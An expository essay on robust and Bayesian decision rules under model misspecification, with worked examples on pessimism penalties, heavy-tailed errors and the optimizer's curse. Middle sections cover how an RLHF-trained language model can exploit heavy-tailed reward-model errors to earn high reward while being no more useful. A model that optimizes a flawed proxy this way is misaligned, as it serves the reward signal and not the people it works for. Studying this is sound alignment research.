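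The robust derivation replaces the observed success with an adversary that moves probability towards low rewards. For the same penalty, the adversary can lower the mean reward of an uncertain answer further than that of a more certain one. Uncertainty therefore hurts an answer here, although it helps when the agent is explaining a success.

Neither correction follows from Bayes' rule alone. The usual training objective in RLHF is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. This objective is linear in the reward r, so an agent that averages over its uncertainty about r replaces it with the posterior mean and makes no correction in either direction.

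### A prior that moves with the stakes

With A and B at β = 1, the robust agent takes A if it must choose only one. To value A, it imagines an adversary that lowers A's mean to 0.96 but leaves B's at 1.3, since B's payoff can't hurt an agent that doesn't hold B. Under that belief, B is the better option. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes the pure worst-case rule in similar terms, as a belief that the agent forms in reaction to its own choice. A neutral agent would choose A under any prior that puts B's mean below A's, but the robust agent didn't use such a prior to value A.

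The two can coincide once the agent is able to split its budget. Let x be the share it puts on B. The payoff then has mean 1 + 0.3x and variance 0.04(1 − x)² + x², so the robust value is

1 + 0.3x − ½[0.04(1 − x)² + x²]

This is highest at x = 0.34/1.04, or about 33%. The adversary lowers each option's mean in proportion to its variance times its share of the budget. A's mean falls by 0.04 × 0.673, to 0.973, and B's falls by 0.327, also to 0.973. At this split, the worst-case belief makes the two options equally good. A neutral agent with this belief would therefore accept the same split, but it would be indifferent between that and any other.

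So far, the pessimist behaves like a neutral agent who thinks B's mean is 0.973 instead of 1.3. Now suppose B's payoff is a quantity that the agent sells at a price of 1, and the price doubles without the agent learning anything new about the quantity. If we repeat the calculation with B's payoff doubled, the best share rises to about 41%, and the implied mean of the quantity falls to about 0.49, which at the new price is again worth roughly as much as A.

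If the implied prior were a belief about the quantity, a price rise would have cut the agent's estimate in half. Ordinary beliefs don't work that way; a fruit grower who hears that apples will sell for twice as much doesn't conclude that her trees will bear half as many. The 0.973 reflects how much protection the agent wanted at one price. At another price it wanted more, because more of its payoff depended on B.

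Hansen and Sargent find the same dependence in a different problem. An analyst has to decide which of two models produced some data, and earns one point for correctly identifying either. With no limit on the adversary, the worst-case prior gives each model a probability of 50%. When the reward for the second model drops to half a point, the worst-case prior gives that model 78%. To earn as much when the second model is true as when the first is, the analyst now has to identify the second correctly more often, and a neutral agent will do that only if its prior gives the second model more weight. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting worst-case priors but don't regard them as the decision maker's actual beliefs.

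This distinction is easy to miss in practice. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) train agents from recorded data, using an ensemble of N models that predict the results of each action. For each action, they keep the k models that predict the lowest value and weight them in proportion to exp(−value/temperature), with the temperature set by the designer. They call the result a posterior, and argue that it follows Bayesian principles because the predicted values depend on the data. But suppose two models were equally likely beforehand and predict values of 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 73% and 27%. If someone doubles every reward, the weights become 88% and 12%, with the same data. Bayes' rule weights a model by how well it predicted the observations, and doubling the rewards doesn't affect that.

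A Bayesian can also rewrite the robust choice in a way that still works when the stakes change. Ranking options by −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] gives the same order as ranking them by E_p[−exp(−r/β)], which is ordinary expected utility with the original distribution p and a utility function that flattens as the payoff rises. Economists use this function to represent risk aversion. An agent that always applies the formula to its total payoff is therefore coherent, with its prior unchanged and its pessimism expressed in its utility function.

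But this rewriting changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The true value V already includes the person's risk aversion. If she is indifferent between V = 1 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 2, a utility function that prefers the certain payoff misrepresents her, even if it reproduces the pessimistic choice. The rewriting also fails if the adversary can distort unknown odds but not known ones, as in Hansen and Sargent's treatment of doubts about the prior. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of landing heads. At β = 1, this kind of agent values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.42, the same bet on tails at 0.42, and the same bet on a fair coin at 0.5. As with the urn, no prior explains all three values, and a change in utility can't explain them either because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

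### What sets the amount of pessimism

Each of these rules contains a number (β, λ or the radius κ) that Bayes' rule doesn't supply, and that number can change the agent's choice. With A and B taken whole, the robust agent chooses A when β is below 1.6 and B when it is above. The number also depends on the units of the payoffs. Halving both payoffs while leaving β at 1 makes A worth 0.495 and B 0.525, so the agent switches to B.

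Hahami and colleagues propose a default value for the adversary's coefficient β in language models. They reuse the coefficient, also written β, that sets the penalty in the RLHF training objective for moving away from the original model, so the engineer doesn't have to tune a second one. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. For example, an engineer may have chosen the existing coefficient to keep the model's writing fluent, which has little to do with how wrong the reward model might be.

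More commonly, the designer picks a confidence level, say 95%, and subtracts enough from each estimate that the result lies below the true value with that probability. But the theory behind such bounds often leaves a constant undetermined. In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) show this for a leading method of learning from recorded data, whose penalty includes a factor c that the user must choose. They simulated a choice between two treatments, once with records that covered both treatments well and once with records that rarely included the worse one, and tried c at 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The results varied widely with c. A small c failed to protect the agent when the records were thin, and a large c penalized good options needlessly when the records were ample.

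Zhou and colleagues replace c with a Bayesian credible set, a region that contains the model's parameters with a posterior probability of 90% or 95%. They score each treatment by the lowest value that any parameters in the region would give it, and pick the treatment with the highest score. Their results were much more stable than those of the method with c.

Even fixing the level at 95% doesn't fix the amount of pessimism. In a linear model with a normal posterior, taking the exact minimum over the standard 95% region amounts to subtracting λ standard deviations, where λ is 1.96 with one parameter, 4.28 with ten and 11.15 with a hundred. Their algorithm approximates this minimum by drawing random parameters from the posterior and keeping the lowest value among those inside the region, so the number of draws matters as well. The extra width makes the bound hold for all treatments at once,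 but two designers who both use a 95% region may differ in their pessimism by a factor of five. The region also accounts only for uncertainty from noise included in the model. If the model is wrong, the region may contain the truth much less than 95% of the time.

Tuning on held-out outcomes avoids these conventions. The designer sets aside some past cases, tries several penalty weights on them and keeps the one whose choices would have been worth the most. This works well if she can see how the chosen options turned out and future cases will resemble past ones. It also comes closest to supporting the claim that pessimism is a patch. Suppose the best weight is well above zero because options like B have been worth 0.8 on average when their posterior means were 1.3. A Bayesian could use the same records to adjust her prior or error model until the average gap of 0.5 disappears, and would then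 need no penalty, at least for that error. Hahami and colleagues similarly suspect that a freely tuned penalty may be compensating for errors in the reward models' stated uncertainty.

A designer who has no held-out outcomes can test decision rules by simulation. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares rules with ambiguity sets of different sizes across the whole range of probabilities that might be correct. A rule with an intermediate-sized set had the best worst-case performance, and the rule that treated the estimated probabilities as exact had the worst. That same rule came first when every possible truth was given equal weight. The simulations showed how each rule performs under each possible truth, but ranking the rules overall required either a prior over those truths or a decision to look only at each rule's worst result.

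Some theorists accept that evidence can't settle the matter and treat the number as a preference. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, for example, call their coefficient an index of the fear of misspecification.

### Does a bound need less knowledge than a prior?

Bayesians see an unstated prior in all this. To choose β or κ sensibly, the designer has to judge how wrong the model might be, which is the kind of judgement a prior expresses. If she can make that judgement, they argue, she should state it as a distribution and average over it.

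The robust side replies that a bound requires less knowledge than a distribution. Suppose an engineer knows that the estimate for B could be off by up to 0.5 either way, and that the estimate for A is practically exact. B's mean is then between 0.8 and 1.8. A Bayesian also has to say how likely each error is. If she treats errors in both directions as equally likely, they cancel, B stays at 1.3 and she chooses it. To prefer A, she would have to expect B's estimate to be more than 0.3 too high on average. The engineer may have no grounds for either view.

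This correctly describes what the engineer knows, but it doesn't yet tell her what to choose, because A's value of 1.0 lies inside B's range. If she maximizes the worst case, she takes A, which is worth 1.0 when B might be worth only 0.8. If she minimizes the largest possible regret, she takes B, because choosing B can leave her at most 0.2 worse off than choosing A, while choosing A can leave her 0.8 worse off than choosing B. Both rules use the same bound and neither needs a distribution, but they lead to different choices. If she doesn't state a distribution, she needs some other reason to prefer one rule to the other.

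*True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024) shows that a natural way of bounding a model's error narrows the range of possible answers as the model's fit to the data worsens. For example, two instruments might measure the same quantity, each with an error of at most 1. If both read 0, the quantity lies between −1 and 1. If one reads 0 and the other 1.8, it lies between 0.8 and 1, a range one tenth as wide, even though the instruments now disagree badly. A Bayesian who was unsure how large the errors might be would take the disagreement as evidence that they are larger than she had thought.

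A set of priors has a related weakness. Suppose the charity evaluator accepts any prior mean from −50 to 50, with a prior standard deviation of 100. She studies thirty charities whose errors have a standard deviation of 50 and whose scores average 40. That average is less than a ten-thousandth as probable under a prior mean of −50 as under one of 40. If she updates every prior separately and then looks for the worst, the prior mean of −50 stays in the set and still drives her decisions. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* warns about worst-case priors that fit the data very poorly, and recommends varying only the part of the prior that no data could revise. That removes the problem, but the analyst must then trust the rest of her prior.

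The reply is strongest when many errors may be connected. Suppose the engineer faces a hundred choices like the one between A and B. To state a full distribution, she would have to say how likely each error is and how the errors depend on one another, and that dependence affects her chance of a very bad total. She can avoid this if she can bound each error. If every estimate for B is off by at most 0.5, a hundred choices of B have a combined expected value of at least 80, whether the errors are independent, identical or chosen by an enemy. A hundred choices of A guarantee an expected 100. A manufacturer's tolerance or a physical limit can support such a bound without any prior over the errors. But an engineer who picks 0.5 because it seems about right is guessing at the size of the errors, just as a Bayesian would.

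## What does pessimism repair when the error model is wrong?

An agent can have an accurate prior for true values and still misjudge how much its scores differ from them. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, as the agent believes, and only its error model is wrong. The neutral agent then loses its guarantee against disappointment. A penalty on uncertainty may recover some of the loss, depending on the mistake in the error model.

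### Errors larger than the agent thinks

Suppose the agent believes errors are normal with variance 1, but their variance is 4. It estimates each option's value as half its score, when the correct estimate is a fifth. Its posterior standard deviation is about 0.71 whatever the score, so a penalty with weight λ subtracts 0.71λ from every estimate. The last column below gives the λ that lowers the agent's estimate to the correct one.

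| Score | Agent expects | Correct posterior mean | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.55 |

The required weight grows in proportion to the score, so no single λ corrects all three estimates. For a score of −3, the agent expects −1.5 but should expect −0.6, so its estimate would need a bonus.

An agent with the wrong error model still ranks options correctly if they all have the same error variance, but it makes bad choices when some are more reliable than others. Suppose the alternative is a safe option worth 1. A noisy option is better only if it scores above 5, but the neutral agent switches to it at 2. A penalty with λ = 2.12 moves the switching point to 5, and the agent then gets every such choice right. If the safe option is worth 0.5, the correct switching point is 2.5. The same penalty puts it at 4, so the agent turns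 down noisy options worth as much as 0.8. A λ tuned to one comparison can therefore fail on another, while the correct error model works for all of them.

The agent could notice that something is wrong, because its scores have a variance of 5 when it expects 2. But the scores alone don't show what to change. Errors with variance 4 would explain the extra spread, and so would true values with variance 4. If the true values are the cause, the agent should keep 80% of each score, and a penalty would make its estimates worse. Scoring some options twice can settle the question, provided the second score's error is independent of the first's. The difference between the two scores has variance 8 if the errors have variance 4, and variance 2 if the true values do.

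### A few very large errors

Now suppose the agent is right about most errors. In 95% of cases the error has variance 1, as it believes, but in the other 5% it has variance 100, perhaps because someone made a slip in a spreadsheet. A high score then has two possible explanations. If w is the probability that the error was an ordinary one, given the score, the correct posterior mean is

w × U/2 + (1 − w) × U/101

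A score of 6 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean with ordinary errors but is unremarkable with the large errors, so w is only 2% even though slips are rare.

| Score | Agent expects | Probability of an ordinary error | Correct posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2 | 73% | 1.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 2% | 0.12 |

The agent picks the option that scored 6, the worst of the three, and gives up 1.35 in expectation. A penalty on its posterior standard deviation can't help, because that standard deviation is the same for all three options. With λ = 1, the agent values them at 0.29, 1.29 and 2.29 and makes the same choice.

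Having more options eventually lowers the average worth of the one the agent picks. If the agent picks the highest score, the winner is worth 0.90 on average out of ten options, 0.40 out of a hundred, and about 0.2 out of a thousand. The average is down to 0.40 with a hundred options because the winner's error comes from the wide distribution 84% of the time.

A penalty that grows with the score can fix the ranking. If the agent subtracts 0.07 times the square of the score, it values the three options at 0.72, 0.88 and 0.48, which is the correct order. But any multiplier below 0.0625 or above 0.083 gives the wrong order. If slips occurred once in 100,000 cases, the option that scored 6 would be worth 2.97, but an agent using the 0.07 penalty would still choose an option worth 2 instead. To choose the multiplier, the designer needs to know roughly how common and how large the slips are, which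 is the knowledge missing from the error model. A penalty that grows with an option's distance from past data also requires knowledge about slips. It helps if they mostly affect unfamiliar options, and a designer who chooses it assumes they do.

The standard penalty can still lead the agent to the wrong option when the uncertainty is measured correctly. Under the correct error model, the posterior standard deviations are 0.73, 1.18 and 1.07. The option that scored 4 is the best of the three, but it has the largest standard deviation because the agent can't easily tell whether the score reflects a slip or a good option. If the agent subtracts more than 1.07 standard deviations from each correct posterior mean, it chooses the option that scored 2 instead.

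### How much a high score reveals

*When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) studies the same problem in firms that survive competition. In its model, a firm's performance is its skill, either 0 or 1, plus luck that stays the same for the firm's life. Each period, the worst-performing tenth of firms exit and new ones replace them. When luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails fall off very slowly, the share rises at first and then falls back close to its starting value of 50%.

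A firm needs extreme luck to clear a very high bar, and if luck follows a Cauchy distribution, one extra point of skill hardly changes its chances. Among firms that perform above 5, about 99% are skilled if luck is normal with variance 1, 73% if it is exponential with mean 1, and 55% if it is standard Cauchy. Raising the bar to 100 leaves the exponential figure at 73% and lowers the Cauchy figure to 50.3%. Denrell and colleagues prove that performance becomes uninformative in this way exactly when luck is long-tailed, meaning that anyone lucky enough to pass a very high bar would almost certainly pass a slightly higher one.

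In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) extend the analysis to true values of any size, with errors independent of those values. They study how the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

- The average falls back to the prior mean if the error's tail is heavier than exponential and sufficiently heavier than the true value's tail. Roughly, the ratio between the two tail probabilities has to grow faster than the threshold itself.
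- The average grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is, and true values have no upper bound.

A score is the sum of true value and error, and the shape of their tails determines how a high score most likely arose. If both are normal with variance 1, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to come from 3 and 3 as from 6 and 0, so a high score is evidence of a high true value. If both instead have densities proportional to exp(−√|x|), large values are less rare, and a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come entirely from one source as from an even split. The cause of a high score is then either a high true value or a large error, and if errors have the slightly heavier tail, it is almost always the error.

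An agent that assumes normal errors will estimate the true value at half the score, however high the score goes, even if the correct estimate is falling back to zero. The λ needed to close that gap grows without limit. Thomas and Kwa call the fall to zero catastrophic, although readers of their post objected that it is only as bad as choosing at random. It can't get worse than that if the error is independent of the true value, because for any given error, requiring a high total only sets a minimum for the true value, which can't lower its average.

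These results concern the limit and can be misleading about ordinary scores. The slip example counts as light-tailed because both of its error distributions are normal, so in principle a high enough score would again indicate a high true value. But an option would have to score about 148 to have the same expected value as the one that scored 4.

Heavy tails can also arise when the errors for each option are normally distributed. Suppose the standard deviation of the error varies across options, following an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3, and the agent sees only the scores. The correct posterior mean peaks at about 0.6, near a score of 2, and drops to 0.24 at a score of 10, because the highest scores mostly belong to the noisiest options. If several sources of error each have their own typical size, the correct estimate can rise and fall more than once, so even a penalty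 that grows steadily with the score would misjudge some options.

### Penalties on unfamiliar behaviour

The KL penalty in RLHF discourages a language model from moving away from the original one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty works if the reward's errors are light-tailed but can fail if they are heavy-tailed. A model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. This can happen even though the penalty seems well suited to large errors, since it strongly discourages answers that the original model almost never gives.

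Suppose one in a trillion of a model's answers gets a reward that is a million points too high. A new model gives such answers once in a thousand times and otherwise behaves like the original. Its average reward is 1,000 points higher, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. If the errors follow a power law, favouring answers with even larger errors raises the average reward more for the same divergence. With normal errors, each extra unit of divergence adds less reward than the last, because the probability of an error falls so fast as its size grows.

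Using the chi-squared divergence instead closes this loophole. It depends on the square of the new probability divided by the old one, and comes to about a million in the same example. In the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post, Kwa points to a theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw. If proxy and true reward are sufficiently correlated under the original model, a limit on the chi-squared divergence also limits how far they can differ. But that limit also prevents the new model from doing anything much more often than the original did, so Kwa expects the method to be useful mainly when the original model is already capable.

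Limiting the search also helps. An engineer might draw n answers from the original model and keep the one with the highest reward. A thousand draws will almost never include a one-in-a-trillion answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the reward's tail is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the reward of the chosen answer grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that this method avoids the severe failures possible under a KL penalty. But a limit on the chosen answer's reward doesn't guarantee that the answer is good. The slip example meets the tail condition, and the average value of the chosen answer still drops to 0.40 with a hundred draws.

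### Errors that depend on the option

Most of these results assume that an option's error is independent of its true value. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post found that implausible. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more pictures of faces than people.

If errors depend on true values, picking the highest score can be worse than picking at random, even if every score is right on average. Suppose options with positive true values always get accurate scores. An option worth −10 scores either 100 or −120 with equal probability, and other bad options follow the same pattern with larger errors for worse options. If very good and very bad options are equally rare, and both become exponentially rarer as they get more extreme, then options worth −10 are far more common than options worth 100, so almost everything that scores 100 is worth −10.

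Making some errors smaller can also do harm. A comment on the post considers normal true values with variance 1 and normal errors with variance 4. If the errors are independent, the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. Removing all error from options worth more than 1 or less than −1 takes away the good options' lucky boosts, so mediocre options with large errors dominate the top scores. The average true value then approaches 1 but never exceeds it. It doesn't fall to 0, as the comment suggests, because the better of the mediocre options need less luck to score highly.

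Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for the normal case. If true values have variance a, errors have variance b and their covariance is c, the agent should keep this fraction of a high score:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that true values vary more than errors do, which keeps the fraction positive. Errors vary more in the example with variances of 1 and 4, where the fraction is 0.2 with c = 0, as before, but −0.25 with c = −1.5. A negative c could arise if the weakest programs put the most effort into polishing their reports. With c = −1.5, an option that scores 4 is worth −1 on average, so the agent should prefer low scores. Subtracting the same penalty from every option doesn't change the agent's ranking, so it still ranks the options backwards.

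Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values. True values are never negative and average 1. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it falls towards zero, the worst possible value, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, the average is roughly 0.01 for one version of their distribution and 0.0001 for a version with lighter-tailed errors. A designer who checks only that the errors have light enough tails could therefore still be badly wrong.

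### Errors that several scores share

Suppose the agent has ten estimates of the same option and they average 2. Each has an error variance of 1, and the agent assumes that the errors are independent. It expects a true value of 1.82, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.30. If half of the error variance comes from a source that all ten estimates share, the correct posterior mean is 1.29. With a hundred estimates and the same average, the agent expects 1.98 and the correct figure is 1.33. The gap grows slightly, but the agent's posterior standard deviation falls to 0.10. The λ needed to close the gap therefore rises from 1.75 to 6.5, because the penalty shrinks as estimates accumulate and the shared error doesn't. Reward models trained on the same data can have this problem.

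Errors shared between options create another difficulty. Imagine two groups of twenty programs, each evaluated with its own survey. Each survey adds a single error with variance 1 to every score in its group, and each score also has an independent error with variance 1. Program A scores 3 in a group that averages 1. Program B scores 2.5 in a group that averages −1. Because the average of twenty true values is probably close to zero, the group averages mostly reflect the surveys' errors. The posterior means are about 1.05 for A and 1.70 for B. A rule that subtracts the same penalty from every score will choose A, whatever the size of the penalty. To choose correctly, the agent has to use the other programs' scores.

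### The Bayesian repair

A Bayesian would handle all of these examples by improving the error model. She can treat the size of the errors as unknown and estimate it from repeated scores, include a small chance of very large errors, and add a term for each source of error that several scores share. The model doesn't have to be exact. In the slip example, suppose the agent believes that 1% of errors have variance 400, when 5% have variance 100. It expects 1.00, 1.93 and 0.47 from the options that scored 2, 4 and 6. These values are wrong, but they are in the right order, so the agent picks the best option.

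Mudd and colleagues tested a similar idea on the prior. Their hybrid method lets the spread of plausible true effects differ between experiments, so that an unusually large result can be shrunk by a smaller fraction. In simulations, they gave the prior the wrong mean, gave the true effects heavier tails than the prior assumed, or selected experiments partly on a second, correlated effect that the analysis ignored. The hybrid estimates were consistently better than the raw ones, and were less affected by these mistakes than estimates that used a single common spread. The common-spread estimates were best when the prior was correct.

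However, their method assumes the size of each experiment's error is known. It therefore treats an extreme result as evidence of an exceptional experiment, which is wrong if the result came from a mistake. A heavy-tailed prior keeps the estimate close to an extreme result, whereas a heavy-tailed error model pulls it back toward the prior mean.

Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, describe a case that needed the heavy-tailed prior. Early in the 1970 season, the baseball player Roberto Clemente had hits in 40% of his first 45 at-bats, against an average of 26.5% among 18 players. The usual normal model shrank every player's figure toward the average by the same proportion and predicted 29.0% for Clemente over the rest of the season. He hit 34.6%. Pericchi and Perez replace the normal prior with a Cauchy prior, which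 shrinks ordinary players' figures at least as much but keeps estimates for extreme results closer to the data. They also show that changing the loss function to penalize errors about exceptional players more heavily gives exactly the same estimates. A penalty that grew with the score would have lowered Clemente's prediction, which was already too low.

An analyst therefore needs evidence about which tail is heavier, and random checks may not provide it. If 5% of scores contain a slip, twenty random checks have a 36% chance of finding none. Checking the winners is much faster because selection favors scores that slips have raised. With a hundred options, checking just the winner has an 84% chance of catching a slip. Rescoring also works if the second error is independent of the first. Denrell and colleagues found that when firms draw new luck every period, the share of skilled firms keeps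 rising even under the Cauchy distribution. But if the slip is in a spreadsheet that both evaluations use, the second score will be just as wrong.

### An estimated posterior is also a proxy

Even a much better error model is still an estimate, so the posterior mean an agent computes from it is only a proxy for the correct one. Picking the highest computed value therefore brings back the optimizer's curse at a second level. Demski makes this point in arguing that Bayesian reasoning may not escape Goodhart's law.

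Suppose a hundred options all have an error variance of 4, but the agent estimates each variance separately and gets 1 for some options, 4 for others and 16 for the rest. An option that scores 3 has a computed posterior mean of 1.5, 0.6 or 0.18, depending on the estimate, so the winner will usually be an option whose noise the agent underestimated. Similarly, if an agent's beliefs are accurate for a group of safe options and poor for a group of unsafe ones, the highest computed values will come disproportionately from the unsafe group, and those options will turn out worse than the agent expected.

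Adding levels doesn't solve the problem. The agent can assign probabilities to different error models, but averaging over them produces another error model, which may also be wrong. If the average is better than the agent's first attempt, the first attempt didn't use everything the agent knew. Still, Bayesian reasoning at the first level may leave a much smaller error for selection to exploit.

The second-level curse gives the robust side a better argument than a general distrust of priors. If the errors in the computed posterior means average zero, the agent knows that the highest figure is probably too high, even if it doesn't know why. But lowering every figure by the same amount doesn't change the choice. To choose better, the agent has to know which figures are least reliable. A Bayesian with that knowledge would shrink those figures a second time toward the prior mean. Near the top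 of the ranking, a penalty on the least reliable figures also lowers them. A tuned penalty may be an easy and reasonable substitute for the second shrinkage, although it will wrongly lower unreliable figures that are already below the prior mean.

Charity evaluators have argued over whether anyone has that knowledge. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), an essay by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of treating children for intestinal worms. The main evidence came from a place with heavy infections, and GiveWell had to discount it for places where infections are light. The analyst doubted that anyone could choose such discounts reliably, and preferred programs that look good under several models. One critic replied that a prior that is hard to defend is also hard to attack, and that counting favourable models creates its own version of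 the curse, since the program with the highest count has probably been lucky in the choice of models.

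## What if the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses?

An agent with a wrong error model can often recover if it also holds a better hypothesis, because repeated scores and checks raise that hypothesis's probability. Realizability is the assumption that at least one hypothesis with positive prior probability describes the world correctly, and many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. When this assumption fails, more evidence can make the agent more confident without bringing it closer to the truth. A penalty based on the agent's uncertainty then shrinks when the agent most needs it.

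### A hidden disaster

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.99 and −200 otherwise. Its mean is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, so an agent that can decline and get nothing should decline. There is a 60% chance that the loss never occurs in fifty trials. If the option pays about 1 and never loses 200 under every hypothesis the agent holds, then after fifty payments of 1 the agent will be almost certain that the option is worth 1.

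The agent's posterior standard deviation is then close to zero, so subtracting a few standard deviations makes no difference. In the other 40% of cases, a disaster occurs during the trials. Every hypothesis gave that outcome a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined.

Fifty clean trials are weak evidence about a risk of this kind. At the usual 95% confidence level, they are compatible with any disaster rate up to 5.8%, but the option stops being worthwhile at a rate of 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 600 clean trials. But only an agent with a disaster rate somewhere in its model can do this calculation.

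### Where the posterior settles

A missing hypothesis also causes trouble when the agent knows that disasters can happen. Suppose it considers only two disaster rates, 0.1% and 5%, but the true rate is 1%. The option is worth 0.80 at the lower rate and −9.05 at the higher one. As trials accumulate, the posterior settles on 0.1%, and the agent keeps taking an option that loses 1.01 on average.

Bayes' rule favours whichever hypothesis gives the observed data the highest probability. R. H. Berk proved in 1966 that if no hypothesis is true, then under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth (cited in van Oosten and Wang, 2026, *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*). That divergence is 0.014 for the 0.1% hypothesis and 0.025 for the 5% hypothesis. The 5% hypothesis gives a slightly lower probability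 to each of the many ordinary trials, and this outweighs its advantage on the rare disasters. The calculation doesn't include the size of the loss, so the posterior would be the same whether a disaster meant a loss of 2 or 20,000. An agent that believed the 5% hypothesis would overestimate the danger but make the right choice.

Berk's result requires a single closest hypothesis. If two are equally close, the posterior may never settle. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also mentions this danger. For example, suppose a coin is fair but the agent considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After a thousand tosses, a surplus of about 32 heads or tails is typical, which puts the odds at roughly 370,000 to 1 in favour of one of the wrong hypotheses, though later tosses can reverse them.

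### Demski's objections and Armstrong's replies

Demski was responding to Stuart Armstrong, another AI alignment researcher, who had argued that an AI system no longer has a Goodhart problem if it properly accounts for all its uncertainty about what people want. The hypotheses in their exchange are candidate utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent maximizes the average of these numbers across the candidates, weighted by each candidate's probability.

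Demski doubts that averaging helps enough, since an average of slightly wrong candidates is still slightly wrong. It may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he considers that a difference of degree. Averaging encourages the agent to hedge, but only weakly. With ten equally likely candidates, the agent will accept a plan that raises nine of them by 1 and lowers the tenth by 8. One example in the comments on the post is an agent that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It will make an object that serves as both only if that object takes less than twice the resources of a paperclip or a staple, whichever takes fewer. Otherwise it makes only the one that takes fewer resources.

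Demski also wants estimates to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could systematically improve them by looking at their size. If options with an estimated value of 0.8 have repeatedly turned out to be worth −1, a calibrated learner lowers its next estimate of 0.8. A Bayesian agent with a misspecified prior may never make this correction. In the example with two disaster rates, it would go on expecting 0.80 and getting −1.01, however many trials it recorded.

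Calibration helps less with the hidden disaster. The agent expected 1 and received 1 all fifty times, so it has nothing to correct. Demski accepts this limit. Records from similar options would help. If a hundred options have the same hidden risk and each is tried fifty times, about forty will have produced a disaster. A calibrated learner could then lower its estimates for the other sixty.

Armstrong agreed that his approach needs realizability and argued that he could secure it by definition. He defines a person's preferences as the output of a procedure that combines observations of the person with some normative assumptions. A large enough set of candidates then automatically includes the correct preferences. He added that the procedure doesn't have to cover every problem in advance, as long as its output identifies a problem when one arises. Demski replied that a large enough set may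 be unattainable in practice and that people don't exactly have utility functions, so he still preferred methods that work without realizability. Armstrong's definition also covers only preferences, so an agent that knew exactly how much its owner would hate to lose 200 would still take the option with the hidden disaster.

Even a candidate on the list can have too little weight to matter. Suppose every utility function runs from 0 to 1, the true one has probability w, and some plan scores 1 on it. That plan's average score is at least w. A plan that scores 0 on the true function can average as much as 1 − w, so it may win if w is below one half. If w is above one half, the winning plan has a true value of at least

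(2w − 1) / w

This is one third when w is 0.6 and 0.89 when w is 0.9.

The disaster example has nearly the same threshold. Suppose the agent gives probability w to the correct hypothesis that the disaster rate is 1%, and the rest to the hypothesis that the option always pays 1. The option's posterior mean is 1 − 2.01w, which stays positive until w reaches 49.8%. A neutral agent will take the option even if it is 45% sure that the option loses money on average. That gamble is reasonable if 45% fairly reflects the evidence, but bad if the figure is low only because the designer added the disaster hypothesis as an afterthought.

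Armstrong objected that Demski's threshold assumes that value rises roughly in proportion to resources, whereas many human values fall steeply if a key ingredient is missing. As with the robot on its row of squares, diminishing returns then protect even an unlikely goal. If the agent divides a budget between two goals, and the value of each rises with the logarithm of its share, each goal gets a share equal to its probability. A goal with a probability of 10% gets a tenth of the budget, but one with a probability of zero gets nothing.

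Demski accepted that some extra assumption was necessary, but he looked for it in the way the agent learns. Hypotheses that fit the same evidence should overlap a great deal, so it should be hard for an action to do well under most of them and very badly under another. He didn't think this was quite enough, and the disaster example supports him, because its two hypotheses differ on only 1% of outcomes but imply opposite decisions about whether to take the option.

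### Fear that every model is wrong

The robust side tries to build this doubt into the decision rule. For a set Q of models that a decision maker can defend but doesn't fully trust, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues value option a at

min over p of { E_p[V_a] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

The adversary can pick any distribution p, subject to a penalty c that grows with the distance from p to the nearest model in Q. The result is the same if the agent finds the option's robust value under each model q in Q and takes the lowest. When c is β times the KL divergence, each robust value is −β log E_q[exp(−V_a/β)].

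Suppose Q contains two models of the disaster option, with disaster rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, but the true rate is 1%.

| | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Robust value at β = 100 | 0.36 | −0.28 |

An agent that is unsure only which of its models is correct uses the lower mean, 0.60, and takes the option. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe such an agent as neutral towards misspecification, even though it uses a worst-case rule. An agent that fears both models are wrong uses a value of −0.28 and declines.

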